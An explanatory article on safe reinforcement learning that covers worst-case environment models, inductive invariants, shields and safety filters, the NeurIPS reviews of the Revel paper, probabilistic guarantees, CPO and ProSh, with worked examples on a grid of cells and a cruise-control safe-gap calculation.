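# Worst-case environment models in safe reinforcement learning: why safety proofs need them and whether they can be written by hand

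## Reinforcement learning, safety proofs and worst-case models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and over many rounds the agent shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Researchers have used the method for games, robots, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. Some of the trials are exploration, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes as trying new actions to gather information. A bad trial does no harm in a simulator, but it can do irreversible damage on a real vehicle or power grid, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for agents that respect safety limits while they learn as well as afterwards.

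The strongest assurance of a reinforcement learning agent's safety is a formal proof that it will never reach an unsafe state. But the agent has to try actions whose results it does not know, and a proof has to cover those results before they happen. The proof cannot rest on the agent's own experience, because at the start there is none. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only by drawing on external knowledge. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) make the same point about robots in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, writing that safety guarantees come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. The most important assumption here is a worst-case model, which describes everything the environment could do in response to an action.

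### Probabilities and sets

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and a transition function P(s'|s, a), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s'*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy, usually written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, and learning is a search for a policy with a high expected total reward. For safety, some states are marked as unsafe, such as those where a drone has crashed or a car has gone over a cliff. Safe exploration means that every policy the agent runs during training, not just the final one, keeps it out of these states.

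Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, put a second description of the environment beside P. This is the worst-case model, P#. For each state and action, P#(s, a) is a set of states, and the set must contain every next state that could occur:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; s' \in P\#(s,a).$$

A worst-case model is sound if it meets this condition everywhere. P# contains no probabilities, so a next state with a one-in-a-million chance counts the same as one with a one-in-two chance.

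Alshiekh and colleagues' running example, a hot-water tank, shows how little such a model can contain. The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows out at between 0 and 1 litres per second, and flows in at between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open. If the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open, it will hold between 50 and 52 litres one second later, and that interval is P#(50, open). If the valve is closed, the interval is 49 to 50. Writing this model doesn't require knowing how often people draw water. It also doesn't require knowing how the heater's energy use depends on the filling level, which is what the agent is there to learn.

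If the sets in P# include states that can never occur, the model is conservative. The safety proof still holds, but the model rules out some harmless actions. If a set omits a state that can occur, the proof no longer guarantees safety in the real environment.

### Reachable sets and inductive invariants

With P# in hand one can compute where a policy might take the agent. Let S₀ be the set of states in which it may start, and let reach₀ be S₀ itself. Each later set collects everything that could follow from the set before it:

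$$\mathrm{reach}_{i+1}(\pi) \;=\; \bigcup_{s \,\in\, \mathrm{reach}_i(\pi)} P\#(s, \pi(s)).$$

The policy is safe if no reachable set, for any number of steps, contains an unsafe state.

Checking this directly could take for ever, since there is a new set for every step. The way round it is an inductive invariant, a set of states φ with three properties:

- φ contains all the starting states;
- φ contains no unsafe state;
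- for every state *s* in φ, the whole of P#(s, π(s)) lies inside φ.

If such a set exists, the policy is safe for any length of time. The agent starts in φ. If it is in a state s in φ at some step, its next state belongs to P#(s, π(s)) because the model is sound, and so lies in φ again. By induction, the agent never leaves φ, which contains no unsafe states. The proof relies on the soundness of P# at every step.

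For example, suppose an agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Cell 5 is unsafe, there is a wall to the left of cell 1, and the agent starts in cell 2. At each step the agent moves left, stays or moves right, and then a wind may push it one cell to the right. The worst-case model fits in a small table.

| Cell | Move left | Stay | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
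| 2 | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | {3, 4} |
| 3 | {2, 3} | {3, 4} | {4, 5} |
| 4 | {3, 4} | {4, 5} | {5} |

If the policy is always to stay, the reachable sets are {2}, {2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. This policy is unsafe because three gusts in a row carry the agent into cell 5. If the policy is always to move left, the reachable sets are {2}, {1, 2} and {1, 2} again. Once a set repeats, no new cells can be reached, so {1, 2} is an inductive invariant for this policy and the agent never enters cell 5.

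The set {1, 2, 3, 4} also works, because moving left from cell 4 leads at worst back to cell 4. A mechanical way to find this larger set is to start with all the safe cells and remove any cell in which every action might lead outside the set, repeating until no more can be removed. Here the first pass removes nothing. If the wind could push the agent two cells, however, moving left from cell 4 could end in cell 5, so cell 4 would be removed. Moving left from cell 3 could then end in cell 4, which is now outside the set, so cell 3 would be removed too, followed by cells 2 and 1 for the same reason. Changing this one number in P# would therefore leave no policy on this line with a safety proof.

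The striking-out procedure has to look ahead. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so the unsafe region effectively includes every state from which the car can no longer stop. They compute the remaining set by solving a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows and the agent must always avoid the unsafe states. In the water tank example, a rule keeps the valve in each new setting for at least three seconds. As much as six litres could flow in during that time with nothing flowing out, so the solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid world in which an adversary that may catch the agent takes the place of the wind. The software computes the safe actions once, before training, assuming that the adversary always makes the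 worst move for the agent.

### Boxes instead of single states

Most real systems have many more than five states. A drone's state is a list of real numbers, so no program can go through every possible state one at a time. Anderson and colleagues use abstract interpretation, a program verification technique that computes with simple shapes enclosing whole sets of states. Their shapes are hyperintervals, or boxes, with one interval for each variable.

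Suppose a cart is between 0 and 1 metres along a track and moving at between 1 and 2 metres per second. It brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and an unknown slope increases or decreases that deceleration by up to 0.5. If the speed is treated as constant within each step, then after a tenth of a second the cart's position is between 0.1 and 1.2 metres and its speed is between 0.85 and 1.95 metres per second. Those two intervals are the new box, and the program repeats the calculation from there.

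The new box overapproximates the reachable states because it bounds position and speed separately. For instance, it includes a cart at 1.2 metres with a speed of 0.85 metres per second, which is impossible. Only a cart that was moving at 2 metres per second gets as far as 1.2 metres, and it cannot have slowed below 1.85. If no box contains an unsafe state, the cart never reaches one. If a box does contain one, either the policy is unsafe or the box was too loose, and the calculation alone cannot settle which. Smaller boxes fit more tightly but take longer to compute.

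A harder problem is that, to push a box through one step, the program must also work out which actions the policy might take anywhere inside the box. This is easy for a policy made of a few linear pieces, but it takes a lot of computation for a neural network, and the network changes with every round of training. Anderson and colleagues call repeated verification of neural networks inside a learning loop computationally infeasible, and their system, Revel, uses a shield to avoid it.

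### The shield

A shield is a component that replaces an action not proven safe with one that is. It needs two policies. One is the neural network *f*, which does the learning and about which nobody has proved anything. The other is a simple backup policy *g*, for which someone has already found an inductive invariant φ. In each state *s* the combined policy *h* follows one rule:

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P\#(s, f(s)) \subseteq \varphi,\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

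The condition in the upper line is the monitor, a test that runs before every action. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah states the rule more plainly as "f(s) if no matter what we stay within ø, otherwise g(s)".

The policy *h* is safe because it never takes the agent out of φ. From any state in φ, if the network's action passes the test, every possible next state lies in φ, because that is what the test checks. If the action fails, the agent takes *g*'s action, and every possible next state lies in φ because φ is an invariant for *g*. So φ is an inductive invariant for *h* as well, and the earlier proof applies unchanged. The proof assumes nothing about *f*, so the network may be untrained, badly trained or picking actions at random, and it may change after every step. Each policy the agent runs during training is therefore safe. Verification also takes less computation, since the program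 proves a property of *g* over a whole region but tests *f* only at the agent's current state.

On the line of cells, let *g* be "always move left", let φ be {1, 2, 3, 4}, and suppose that the network always proposes to move right because there is a reward near the right-hand end. In cell 2, the shield allows this move because it could lead only to cell 3 or 4. In cell 3, the move could lead to cell 5, so the agent moves left instead. The agent wanders between cells 2, 3 and 4 and never enters cell 5. With the smaller invariant {1, 2}, the shield would be just as safe but much less useful, because it would stop the agent from moving right even in cell 1, where no wind in the model could carry it to danger. Much of the practical work on shields aims to make φ large.

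Control engineers have used the same arrangement for longer, under the name "safety filter". *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. The filter's guarantee likewise holds only if the system starts inside the invariant set. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac and Akametalu (2017) designed such a filter to work with any learning algorithm. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters make this kind of binary choice between the learner's action and a safe one.

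*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes two alternatives to replacing the action: projection, where the filter substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one, and masking, where the agent chooses only from safe actions. All three methods kept the agent safe in the paper's experiments, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. All three also need a model that overapproximates the real system, and Krasowski and colleagues write that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no such model exists.

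The shield normally has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train an agent when the shield overrules its action. The first punishes the rejected action, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. The second gives the rejected action the reward that its replacement earned. The agent then has no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

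### Never, rarely and on average

Everything so far concerns one kind of promise: the agent never enters an unsafe state. Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning promises something weaker, and the word "safe" covers all of it. Write N for the number of steps, in a run of fixed length, that the agent spends in unsafe states. Then the promises are

$$N = 0 \text{ always}, \qquad \Pr(N \ge 1) \le \delta, \qquad \mathbb{E}[N] \le d.$$

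The promise in the middle allows an accident with probability at most δ. The promise on the right limits only the average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limits on an expected total cost are among the most popular formulations, partly because such a cost has the same mathematical form as the reward and existing algorithms can handle it with little change.

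The average number of unsafe steps per run does not show how those steps are distributed across runs. Suppose that one run in a thousand spends 100 steps in unsafe states and the rest spend none. The average is 0.1, the same as if one run in ten had a single unsafe step. The average does limit the probability of an accident, since Pr(N ≥ 1) is never larger than E[N], where N is the number of unsafe steps in a run. If the average is at most 0.01, so is the probability, but a limit of 1 or more on the average does not restrict the probability at all. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the inequality by choosing a cost function for which a limit on the average cost implies the desired limit on the probability. A low accident probability does not imply an equally low average. An agent that enters an unsafe state in one run out of a hundred, and then stays there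 for 100 steps, has an accident probability of 0.01 and an average of 1.

It also matters whether the probability applies to each step or to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues' middle level of safety requires the constraint to hold with probability at least *p* at each step. A robot that breaks its speed limit with probability 0.01 at each step, independently, meets that standard with *p* = 0.99 for as long as it runs. Over 100 steps, however, the probability that it breaks the limit at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Wachi and colleagues use the stricter whole-run form, which they note is hard to solve directly.

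Weaker safety guarantees require less knowledge of the environment. According to Krasowski and colleagues, methods that treat safety as a soft constraint, through a penalty or a limit on expected cost, need no explicit model of the environment, because the agent learns about danger by encountering it. This is acceptable where an unsafe action does little damage. Methods with probabilistic guarantees use a probabilistic model, either supplied by people or fitted to data, and still occasionally allow unsafe actions. Only a guarantee that the agent will never act unsafely requires sets that contain everything the environment might do.

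Guaranteeing that an accident never happens can rule out valuable actions. In cell 4, staying put for one step might earn a large reward, but the shield forbids it whether the wind blows one step in ten or one in a million. This is the usual reason for using a probabilistic shield, but checking each action locally is then no longer enough to guarantee safety. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) examine a common design that compares each action's risk with the lowest risk available in that state. In their example, the limit on the probability of an accident is 0.1, but the shield allows every action, so a policy can take three successive risks of 0.1, for a total of 0.271.

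They also prove that no shield design can fix this completely. For example, a coin toss might send the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, when the probability of an accident must not exceed one half. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is not. When the agent is about to take the fatal door in the left-hand room, whether to stop it depends on what it would have done in the right-hand room, which the shield cannot observe. So a shield that keeps every policy within the limit must sometimes interfere with a policy that was already within it. If the requirement is instead that the agent never leaves φ, the conflict disappears, because whether an action could lead outside φ depends on the present state and P#, not on what the agent would have done elsewhere.

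## Why a safety proof needs a worst-case model

In 2020, four reviewers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS assessed the paper on Revel, *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, and all four questioned its worst-case model. Their reviews and the authors' reply contain most of the positions that researchers take on such models.

### The reviewers' objections and the reply

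Reviewer 1 favoured accepting the paper but considered it a weakness that the method relies on a fixed worst-case model, P#, and that the first shield must be built by hand. Reviewer 2, who did not know formal verification, asked why it was reasonable to assume that the learner has an explicit formula for P#. Reviewer 4 asked how a user would specify P#. Reviewer 3 wrote, "Assuming P# is available seems very unrealistic on real-world problems." They called this a minor point and accepted that a safety guarantee needs the assumption, but asked what a practitioner should do in a completely unknown domain.

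Reviewer 3's main worry was that Revel trains a neural network to imitate its shield, and since imitation is rarely perfect, this might introduce unsafe behaviour. Anderson and colleagues replied that the imitation step does not change the backup policy *g* or the invariant φ, so it cannot affect the proof. When Reviewer 1 asked for computing times, they reported 8 to 10 hours of training on a six-core desktop machine. They had also tried to verify a neural network directly on one of their simpler benchmarks, but the tool had proved nothing after half an hour, and training needs thousands of such checks.

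They argued that a safety proof is a guarantee about the states the agent will reach in future, and that those states are not well defined without a worst-case model, which is why all earlier formal work had also required one. They added that people can often write such a model by hand, because it only has to limit what the environment can do. Their cruise-control benchmark, for instance, limits little besides how hard cars can brake and accelerate. It might also be possible to learn likely worst-case models through exploration, but they considered this a separate and difficult problem and left it for future work.

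None of the reviewers of *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* returned to P# in their final comments. The chair recommended borderline acceptance and named slow policy updates as the reviewers' main remaining concern. So the paper was accepted without anyone settling how realistic the assumption is. The published version lists the fixed worst-case model as a limitation.

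### Two environments with the same record

The real environment has a transition function that determines which states a policy can reach, even if nobody has written it down. The claim that future states are not well defined without a worst-case model is therefore too strong if taken literally. But nobody knows the real transition function, so a better version of the argument is about what anyone can infer from the agent's experience.

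Take the row of five cells again, with cell 5 unsafe, but without the table of possible moves. The agent has a long record of staying put and moving left, and has never moved right. Now compare two environments:

- In environment A, moving right from cell 2 takes the agent to cell 3 or 4.
- In environment B, moving right from cell 2 takes the agent straight to cell 5.

Every other transition has the same probability in both. If D is the agent's record so far, then

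$$\Pr(D \mid A) = \Pr(D \mid B),$$

because D contains no move on which A and B differ. Whatever odds someone gave the two environments beforehand, the record leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a verification program reads D and reports that moving right from cell 2 is safe. In environment B, the program would receive the same input and make the same report, but the report would be false. A program that never makes a false report therefore cannot approve the move unless it has a premise that excludes B. Trying the move would show whether it is safe, but in B the trial would cause the accident. Actions the agent has already tried can raise the same problem, since a rare outcome may not have occurred yet.

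D does not rule out environment B, though B may seem absurd because the agent has never jumped three cells at once. Ruling it out requires a limit on next states, namely that the agent cannot make such a jump, and that limit comes from knowing something about how the agent moves.

This works for any premise, not just a limit on jumps. Let 𝓔 be the set of all environments that fit both the record and whatever premises someone is willing to accept. Then

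$$P\#_{\mathcal{E}}(s,a) = \bigcup_{E \in \mathcal{E}} \{\, s' : P_E(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \,\}$$

is a worst-case model, and it is sound as long as the real environment belongs to 𝓔. The program can approve moving right from cell 2 only if this set leaves out cell 5. The premise might be a law of physics, a top speed or an assumption that similar actions have similar results. In each case it helps the proof by implying a bound on next states. Even a human teacher who steps in to prevent catastrophes, an approach that Alshiekh and colleagues compare with their shields, needs some such bound in mind to know when to step in.

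Someone has to assume a bound on the possible next states, but it can be incomplete. Proving that "always move left" is safe from cell 2 requires only the possible results of moving left from cells 1 and 2, so the rest of the table can stay blank. The bound can also be inexact, since a conservative model can still support a proof. A person doesn't have to write the bound by hand. A program could fit it to data if someone accepts a rule for inferring the results of untried actions from those of tried ones, and that rule would then be the premise that excludes environment B.

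For Reviewer 3's completely unknown domain, the answer is discouraging. If no premise excludes anything about untried actions, no practical workaround keeps the guarantee.

### A model that allows everything

One worst-case model is sound in every environment and takes no effort to write. It says that anything can happen:

$$P\#(s,a) = S \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

where S is the set of all states. No proof can use it. An inductive invariant φ would have to contain all of S, including the unsafe states. Every policy fails, however cautious. A shield built on this model would reject every action that the network proposed and would have no backup policy to put in its place.

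Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve. A useful worst-case model must also exclude enough outcomes that, for each state in φ, at least one action has all of its possible results inside φ. If the model is too vague about every action in some state to meet this condition, the agent must never enter that state, and the model must be precise enough about other states to identify actions that avoid it.

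### Whether earlier systems all had a worst-case model

Anderson and colleagues claimed that all formal work had needed a worst-case model and cited three earlier systems, and they were right about those three. Alshiekh and colleagues assumed a coarse, conservative abstraction with finitely many states. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), assumed a model for which they had proved a set of control choices safe, and had the agent check while running that its observations still fitted the model. Zhu and colleagues, in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), assumed a transition system with infinitely many states and used a simple program and its inductive invariant as a shield.

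If the model turns out to be wrong, the agent in Fulton and Platzer's system stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn its way back to states that the model covers. This is sensible, but the safety proof does not apply during the return, since it holds only while observations fit the model.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the more cautious claim that most formal methods, rather than all, can ensure safety only in environments known in advance. The difference matters because at least one earlier system with roots in formal methods started with much less knowledge of its environment. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020), Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening gave their agent only a rough belief about its own movements and a view of which nearby states are unsafe. The agent uses its record of past moves to estimate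 the risk that an action will soon lead to an unsafe state, and it avoids actions whose estimated risk reaches a set threshold. As it becomes familiar with a state, it looks fewer steps ahead and allows itself more actions.

In one test, a robot had to cross a narrow bridge on a slippery 20-by-20 grid. Its initial belief was that every move succeeds, but 15% of moves actually sent it to a random neighbouring cell or left it where it was. That belief is unsound as a worst-case model, yet the robot never entered an unsafe cell in 500 training episodes. Without the protection, it did so in 36% of episodes. Hasanbeig and colleagues had chosen the risk threshold and the range of sight to suit this grid. In the game Pacman, the agent still failed in 10.77% of 20,000 training episodes, down from 52.69% without the protection. The method therefore reduces risk greatly without a sound worst-case model,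 but it does not guarantee that an accident will never happen.

So the claim about earlier work holds for systems that promise no accidents at all. It fails for formal methods in general.

### The case for a probabilistic guarantee

Perhaps an absolute guarantee is the wrong goal. Many researchers would settle for a limit on the probability of an accident or on the average cost, and there are good reasons to agree.

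Heck and colleagues write that absolute safety is unattainable in many settings, and that a classical shield may block most of the available actions. Absolute safety was unattainable in the row of cells with two-cell gusts, however rare the gusts were.

Another objection is that a proof is only as certain as its worst-case model. Suppose the engineers who wrote the model, P#, think there is a 1% chance that it omits something. Then they can promise only that the agent will avoid an accident with at least 99% probability. If the promise is probabilistic anyway, they might as well aim for a probabilistic guarantee directly and skip the model.

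The strict guarantee can also rule out the best policy. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a small problem with an expected-cost limit of 0.5. The best permitted policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, with an expected cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. A classical shield would always block the costly action, so the agent would never find this policy.

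The two environments show how far a weaker promise can go with no knowledge of the untried move. Let *q* be the probability that the agent moves right from cell 2 at some point in its next run. In environment B the probability of an accident is then at least *q*. If the agent must keep that probability below δ, and cannot tell whether it is in A or B, then

$$q \le \delta.$$

With δ = 0.01, the agent may try the unknown move in one run out of a hundred. If the limit d is on expected cost instead, and an accident has cost K, the condition is qK ≤ d. With d = 1 and K = 100, the agent may again try the move in one run out of a hundred.

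This is an advantage over the absolute guarantee, under which *q* must be zero. If the agent survives the move, it knows that it is in A and can use the move freely from then on. The agent needs some familiar and harmless behaviour for its other runs, and a limit on expected cost also requires someone to know how bad an accident could be, but nobody has to specify where the untried move leads. However, the allowance is small and must cover all the unknown actions in a run. An agent that faces thousands of such actions, as most learning agents do, needs some other source of knowledge to make much progress.

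### Giving unsafe states a very large cost

Reviewer 4 proposed replacing the worst-case model with something simpler, a penalty on unsafe states. If the penalty is large enough, the reviewer suggested, ordinary algorithms that minimise the expected penalty should avoid those states.

For an agent that knows the transition probabilities, the proposal nearly works. Suppose that a risky action gains G over the best safe one and causes an accident with probability *p*, and that an accident costs K. The agent takes the risk if

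$$pK < G.$$

With G = 10 and K = 1,000,000, the agent accepts any risk below one in 100,000. Raising K lowers this threshold, and in an environment with finitely many states, a large enough K makes the agent avoid every accident it can.

A learning agent does not know the probabilities, though. Anderson and colleagues replied that a method which expresses safety through the reward must visit a state at least once to measure the reward there. But in Revel's own set-up the user marks the unsafe states in advance, so a programmer could give the agent the penalty for them. The agent still doesn't know which actions lead to those states. It can find out by taking such an action, but that causes the accident it was supposed to avoid. It can generalise from similar actions, but that again requires an assumption about untried actions. Or it can treat every untried action as if it carried the penalty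 K, but then it never tries anything new. The size of K doesn't help it choose among these options, because environments A and B produce the same record and hence the same estimate for the untried move.

Reviewer 4 also wondered about MuZero, a program that plans many steps ahead using a learned prediction function. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that someone would have to verify this function against a worst-case model to obtain the guarantee that Revel gives.

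### Constrained policy optimization

A more careful approach keeps the cost separate from the reward and limits the cost. The best-known algorithm of this kind is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. The user sets a limit *d* on the expected total cost. In each round, the algorithm collects data with its current policy and estimates how slightly different policies would change the reward and the cost. It then moves to the most rewarding nearby policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. These estimates are reliable only close to the current policy, so the algorithm takes small steps within a "trust region" around that policy.

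CPO needs no P#, but it offers a weaker guarantee. According to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the accuracy of its cost bound depends heavily on the size of the trust region, and nothing formally guarantees that an update is safe, even late in training. When Anderson and colleagues ran CPO for comparison, it entered unsafe states on eight of their ten benchmarks, as did an ordinary learner with a penalty for violations. This doesn't show that CPO exceeded its cost limit, since a limit on average cost allows some violations.

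### ProSh and its learned critic

ProSh, short for "probabilistic shielding via risk augmentation", is a more direct attempt to get a formal guarantee during training without a model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say it assumes no knowledge of the environment's dynamics. It combines CPO's limit on expected cost with a shield that acts before every step.

The agent carries a risk budget *x*, the expected future cost it may still incur. The budget starts at the user's limit *d*, or a little below it for safety. A neural network called the backup critic estimates Q_b(s, a), the lowest expected future cost any policy could achieve after taking action *a* in state *s*. The backup action in each state is the one with the lowest estimate.

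At each step the agent's main policy proposes a probability p_a for each action, along with a budget y_a for what happens if it takes that action. The shield then does the following:

1. If any y_a is below Q_b(s, a), the shield raises it to that value, because the critic estimates that no policy could manage on less.
2. If the average of the budgets, weighted by the probabilities, is no more than *x*, the proposal stands.
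3. If the average is more than *x*, the shield mixes in the backup action with a probability λ just large enough to bring the average down to *x*.
4. If even the backup action needs more than *x*, the agent takes the backup action anyway.

Leaving out the discounting of future costs, λ in the third step solves

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_a p_a y_a + \lambda\, Q_b(s, a_{\text{backup}}) = x.$$

Suppose the remaining budget is 0.2, the main policy proposes an action with an expected cost of 0.5, and the backup action has an expected cost of 0.1. Then λ is 0.75, so the agent takes the risky action one time in four.

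After the step, the budget rises if the new state is riskier than the critic predicted and falls if it is safer. If the critic is accurate, the budget falls on average by the cost the agent just incurred.

The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Let Q_b* be the true lowest expected cost, and let Δ_b be the largest difference between Q_b and Q_b* over all states and actions. Future costs are discounted by a factor γ_c per step. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the starting budget x₀ is at least what the critic thinks necessary, the expected cost C satisfies

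$$C \;\le\; x_0 + \frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

With a perfect critic, the cost stays within the budget. But in the paper's experiments γ_c is 0.995, so the last term is 400 times Δ_b. With a budget of 10, an error of 0.025 doubles the bound. Each step in the experiments costs at most 1, so the discounted total cannot exceed 200 under any policy. The bound reaches 200 when the error is 0.475, so it is uninformative for errors of that size or larger.

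The critic's largest error may well be at an action that the agent has never tried, as environments A and B show. Suppose that moving right from cell 2 leads to no future cost in A and to a cost of 1 in B. The critic learns from the same record in both, so its estimate is the same and must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. The guarantee is empty in that environment, and the record does not show whether the agent is in it. An overestimate does little harm because the shield then avoids the move, but an underestimate lets the agent take it. Knowing in advance that the critic's error is small requires an assumption about actions that the agent has not tried, just as with P#.

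Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which the error shrinks to zero. For problems small enough to store in a table, the condition is "sufficient exploration". Hasanbeig and colleagues note that the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning, the algorithm in question, assumes infinitely many visits to each state and action, which would include the fatal move. Such results describe a critic after long training, but exploration has to be safe from the start of training. The ProSh paper acknowledges that safety during training depends on what the agent has learned about the environment, and it suggests a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy as future work.

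ProSh did well when Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks with three random seeds each. Its cost stayed within the limit throughout training on two running and hopping tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks that involved driving in circles. On the two hardest tasks, where a robot must reach a goal without touching hazards, the average cost stayed within the limit, but the spread between seeds sometimes exceeded it. CPO exceeded the limit on all six tasks. PPO-Saute, a rival method, was safer than ProSh on the hazard tasks but earned very little reward there.

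These results suggest that a learned critic can be accurate enough to be useful long before anyone can prove that it is. They also use a much weaker standard of safety than Revel's. In the hazard tasks, each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to a total with a limit of 5, so an agent that touches a hazard in every run can still count as safe.

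## What a worst-case model must constrain

A worst-case model supports a proof only if it excludes some outcomes, so whoever writes one has to decide which limits the proof needs. A proof may need very few, as in the cruise-control benchmark from *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### A safe gap behind another car

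In this benchmark, the agent's car should follow a lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. At each step the lead car picks a random acceleration from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. To follow closely, the agent has to learn something about the shape of this curve, but the safety proof needs only the cut-off points. Without them, the lead car could brake arbitrarily hard with some tiny probability, so no finite limit on its braking would be sound.

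Let *d* be the gap between the cars. The other quantities are:

- *v* and *w*, the speeds of the following car and the lead car;
- *T*, the reaction time, which is the longest delay before the follower starts to brake;
- *A*, the follower's greatest acceleration, and *b*, the braking it can be sure of;
- *B*, the lead car's hardest braking.

The worst case is that the lead car brakes at *B* just as the follower starts to accelerate at *A*. During the reaction time the follower travels vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. A car that slows at a constant rate *r* from speed *u* travels u²/(2r) before it stops, so the follower then needs another (v + AT)²/(2b). The lead car stops after w²/(2B). The follower therefore stops short of the lead car if

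$$d \;\ge\; vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} - \frac{w^2}{2B}.$$

Any other behaviour within these limits is at least as safe, because at every moment the lead car is at least as far forward and the follower at least as far back.

The formula uses only the cars' stopping positions, so it applies when the follower is never the slower car, because the gap is then smallest once both cars have stopped. A follower with much stronger brakes can violate this condition. Suppose the lead car slows from 10 m/s at 2 m/s², while the follower slows from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² with no delay. The formula requires an initial gap of 31.25 metres, but the follower gains 33.3 metres on the lead car before it becomes the slower of the two. The cars would therefore crash from an initial gap of 32 metres, even though the formula allows it.

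Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with T = 0.5 s, A = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s². The follower needs 95.3 metres to stop and the lead car needs 56.3, so the safe gap is about 39.1 metres.

This calculation also gives a shield. The backup policy *g* is to brake, and its invariant φ contains the states where d ≥ v²/(2b) − w²/(2B), again assuming the follower is never slower than the car ahead. The inequality for *d* above is exactly the condition for the cars to be in φ after the follower accelerates for another *T* seconds, so it can serve as the monitor's test.

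The model leaves out the engine, fuel use, the lead driver's habits and the reward. It does not need the lead car's top acceleration either, because a lead car that speeds up only widens the gap. The agent can learn what it needs to know about these from experience, and mistakes about them cannot cause a crash while the limits hold.

On this benchmark, the shield updates took 56 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,097 seconds for training the network. Anderson and colleagues attribute the speed of the updates to a relatively simple safety property. CPO, the algorithm that limits expected cost, averaged 673 safety violations per run on the same task.

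### Limits that are too loose or too tight

Someone has to choose *B* without knowing which car will be in front. The choice has a large effect, as do the formula's other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Safe gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 39.1 m |
| Lead car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 50.3 m |
| Lead car brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 20.3 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 95.3 m |
| Follower can be sure of only 4 m/s² | 79.1 m |
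| Follower reacts with no delay | 18.8 m |
| Lead car may be 1 m/s slower than measured | 42.8 m |

If no car can brake harder than 8 m/s², a limit of 10 makes the model conservative, and the shield rejects a safe gap of 45 metres. The higher limit also adds 11 metres to the required gap, so the road carries fewer cars. A lane of 4.5-metre cars, all moving at 30 m/s, carries about 2,480 cars an hour with the shorter gap and 1,970 with the longer one.

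A limit of 6 m/s² on the lead car's braking is too tight and makes the model unsound. The follower keeps a gap of 20.3 metres, and if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower may hit it about three seconds later while travelling 10 m/s faster. This could happen even though the proof contained no error in its reasoning. Anderson and colleagues warn that users of their own system who specify the environment badly may feel "an unwarranted sense of security".

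A limit that is too loose is also easier to notice than one that is too tight, because the car hangs back too far every day. A tight limit may go unnoticed for years, until a lead car brakes harder than the model allows. This is a good reason to err on the loose side, and road-safety rules that use similar formulas involve the same choice. But in dense traffic, a shield that enforced a 95-metre gap would make the car nearly useless.

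The limits for *A* and *B* should err upwards, because the model needs values that the cars never exceed. The limit for *b* should err downwards to a value that the follower always reaches, so a brochure figure for new tyres on a dry road is too high.

### The agent's own equipment

A worst-case model must include the limits of the agent's actuators, the parts that carry out its actions. These limits are easy to forget because the agent chooses its actions, but it does not control how well the actuators carry them out. If the model has the following car braking at 6 m/s² and worn tyres allow only 4 m/s², the action "brake" leads to states outside P#, and the car keeps a gap of 39.1 metres when it needs 79.1 metres.

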